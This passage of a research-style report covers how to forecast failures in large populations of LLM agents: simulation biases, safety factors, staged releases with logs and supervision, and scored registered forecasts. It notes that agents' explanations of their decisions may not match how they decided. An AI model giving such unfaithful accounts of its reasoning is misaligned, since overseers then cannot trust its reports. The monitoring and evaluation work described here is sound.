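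Private misunderstandings can also cause an error that does not shrink as the population grows, if equal changes in agents' beliefs produce unequal changes in their behavior. Suppose 60% of agents act when they believe a price is 3, 90% when they believe it is 4, and 100% when they believe it is 5. If the price is 4 but half the agents read it as 3 and half as 5, then 80% will act. A model of the average agent would predict 90%. In Itkin's test of households' decisions to work, an error of this kind stayed at 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200.

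All these systems use agents as stand-ins for people, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) considers agents alone inadequate even for that purpose. Zheng and colleagues say they aim to match a full run of the same model, not real people. A model playing a citizen with an opinion may also behave quite differently from the same model buying supplies for a company. The techniques could be useful for studying deployed agents, but the existing results mostly aren't about them.

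### Varying composition and network on purpose

Researchers can vary the features most likely to matter, such as the mix of models or the number of contacts, rather than copy one deployment as closely as possible. Running the experiment across a range of each feature shows which settings produce the failure. Researchers can then combine these results with field data on how common each setting is to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

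Guan and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents discussing a topic for 20 days on different networks. On three sparse networks, the share of sceptics stayed between 33% and 39%, close to where it began. On three dense ones, including part of a real friendship network from the streaming site Twitch, it rose to between 49% and 64%. An experiment on only one sparse network would have missed this rise. Results also varied with language. When agents discussed short videos, 30% of exchanges in Chinese changed someone's opinion, compared with 25% in French.

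Researchers need to vary features together as well as one at a time. Itkin varied whether the prompts for EconAgent's households had the model reason before deciding, and whether they described inflation in plain or dramatic language. The table shows the resulting correlation between unemployment and inflation.

| | Plain language | Dramatic language |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
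| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Researchers who tested the wording only on a reasoning model would have concluded that it hardly matters. Without reasoning, it makes the correlation disappear.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly as researchers vary more features. Five mixes of models, four networks, three group sizes and three kinds of owner make 180 settings, or 3,600 runs with 20 repeats each. Researchers can run fewer settings by covering every pair of features instead of every combination, which takes at least 20 settings here, but they may then miss a failure that requires a specific combination of three features. Both methods may also miss failures that depend on features the researchers did not think to vary.

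### Safety factors

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a safety margin to simulated failure rates, as engineers do when they don't fully trust a calculation. If a failure occurs at rate p in the simulation, the organisation multiplies it by a factor n and plans for a rate of p × n. For example, a simulated rate of 0.2% and a factor of 10 would mean planning for 2%. They say the factor should be small for a well-tested simulation of a restricted setting and larger for a complex one, but give no numbers.

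The factor for converting a simulated failure rate into a deployed one would ideally come from a record of past comparisons. For each earlier system, the organisation would divide the failure rate in deployment by the rate in simulation, then use the largest ratio as its factor. If the new system is similar to k earlier ones, the chance that its ratio exceeds all of theirs is 1/(k + 1). Three comparisons would therefore leave a 25% chance that the factor is too small, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 19. Nobody has that many for populations of agents. OpenAI's replayed conversations come closest, but they test one model at a time.

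Without a record, the size of the factor is largely guesswork. Suppose an organisation thinks each of five gaps (size, composition, people, network and time) could make its simulation too optimistic by a factor of three. If all five errors point the same way, the combined factor is 3⁵, or 243. If they are independent and as likely to help as to hurt, a comparable margin is 3^√5, or about 12, and the organisation has no good way to choose between the two figures.

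Multiplication also fails when the simulation produces no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. The organisation could multiply the upper bound instead, but after 50 runs without a failure that bound is 6%, and multiplying it by 12 gives 72%, which is too high to be useful. The right factor also depends on the population size. In the server example, the factor for results from 80 agents is just under 1 for a population of 500, 5 for 1,000 and almost 9 for 10,000.

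The 2025 report assumes that one organisation controls every agent. A follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that cross organisational boundaries. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on open public infrastructure with no central authority. They expect population-scale failures in the open tier, and they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the remaining research gaps.

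These tiers also affect what an organisation can simulate. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can copy all of them into a test. On a shared marketplace, it may know the rules but not its partners' models or prompts, and on the open internet it may not know how many agents there are. This justifies a larger factor at each successive tier, though there is no evidence on how much larger. The larger factor is also less useful at those tiers, because the insurer would be preparing for failures that only other organisations can prevent.

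### Releasing agents in stages

The most direct way to study a large population is to watch a real one grow. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to a realistic but isolated test, then to a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, the organisation compares the results with its expectations from earlier stages and finds the reason for any mismatch before going further.

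A population that grows tenfold at a time goes from 100 agents to a million in four steps, so each forecast only has to cover a population ten times larger than the last one observed. In the server example, the overload would appear at 1,000 agents, when the organisation could still switch them off and buy a bigger server.

The organisation needs logs to learn from each stage. Reid and colleagues list what to log: the agents' actions, their messages with times and recipients, their stored memories and plans, and the state of the environment. Language models can search these logs for failures much faster than people can, but the organisation should first check the models' findings against human ones, and check again whenever the system changes. It should not rely on agents' explanations of their decisions, which may not match how they reached them. Where several companies' agents interact,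 each company's log records only part of the interaction, and combining the logs requires a reliable way to identify agents. The 2026 report names identity standards as another gap.

Pilots can look safer than full deployment because people watch them more closely. An organisation can guard against this by reducing supervision to the level planned for full deployment before adding agents. If it does both at once, it won't know which change caused a new problem.

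Staged release is also slow. Higher margins took about a year to appear at German petrol stations. Waiting that long at each of the four sizes below a million would take four years, and few companies would do it. Small stages cannot rule out rare failures either. If 1,000 agents with 100 interactions each per day run for a month without a failure, a million agents could still have about 100 failures a day.

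Two other problems are harder to solve by waiting. First, switching agents off does not always undo their effects, since a population can keep a bad convention after the agents that introduced it have left. Second, a company controls only its own release. If 50 companies each run a careful pilot with 1,000 agents on the same marketplace, it will have 50,000 agents even though nobody has tested more than 1,000.

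### Registering predictions and scoring them

Researchers can use each new stage to test a forecast. Before the release, they register the forecast with a date that they can't later change. They might predict, for example, that between 0.5% and 2% of orders on a marketplace will fail in the first 90 days after it reaches 10,000 agents. They should also define a failed order and specify how they will score the result. Otherwise, they can choose criteria that fit the outcome, much as the towns in Emergence World were labeled only after the runs had ended.

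For a yes-or-no event, a common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For failure rates, researchers can record the ratio of the forecast rate to the actual rate. They should also score a simple forecast, such as "the same rate as at the last stage", because the simulation has added nothing if the simple forecast does better.

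Itkin's work shows how registering predictions in advance can help, although it tested them on simulations, not a deployment. Before feeding different signals to the simulated households, Itkin registered five predictions about how the substitutes' errors would behave for each of two decisions. All five held for how much to spend, but only three held for whether to work. The two failures led Itkin to identify the permanent error caused by uneven responses. In a later test on 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models, three core predictions held for every set except the one from GPT-4o mini, a small model.

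A few scores are weak evidence that a researcher's forecasts are reliable or unreliable. Even if a researcher's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, there is about a 7% chance that three or more of the first ten will miss. Researchers also have to publish every registered forecast, because publishing only the successes would make anyone look reliable. A public forecast may change the outcome, so researchers should either keep it sealed until the forecast period ends or state what response they expect.

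Over time, the scores could provide better evidence for the other methods, because each comparison between a simulated failure rate and a deployed one adds one of the ratios needed to choose a safety factor. The table shows which methods apply to each gap between laboratory and deployment.

| Method | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a trend across group sizes | Size, as long as the same mechanism is at work | Thresholds beyond the largest run; people; rarity |
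| Very large simulations with simplified agents | Size; some effects of network | Composition, people and time, all of which the agents' simplicity distorts |
| Varying composition and network | Composition; network | Untested combinations; how common each setting is in deployment; time |
| Safety factors | None directly, but they add a margin for all of them | Failures that never appeared in the simulation; the right size of the margin |
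| Staged release with logs | Size, people, composition and network; time, if the stages are long | Rare failures; agents that other organisations release |
| Registered predictions | None directly, but they measure the error that remains | Rare failures, which seldom occur in time to be scored; failures nobody thought to forecast |
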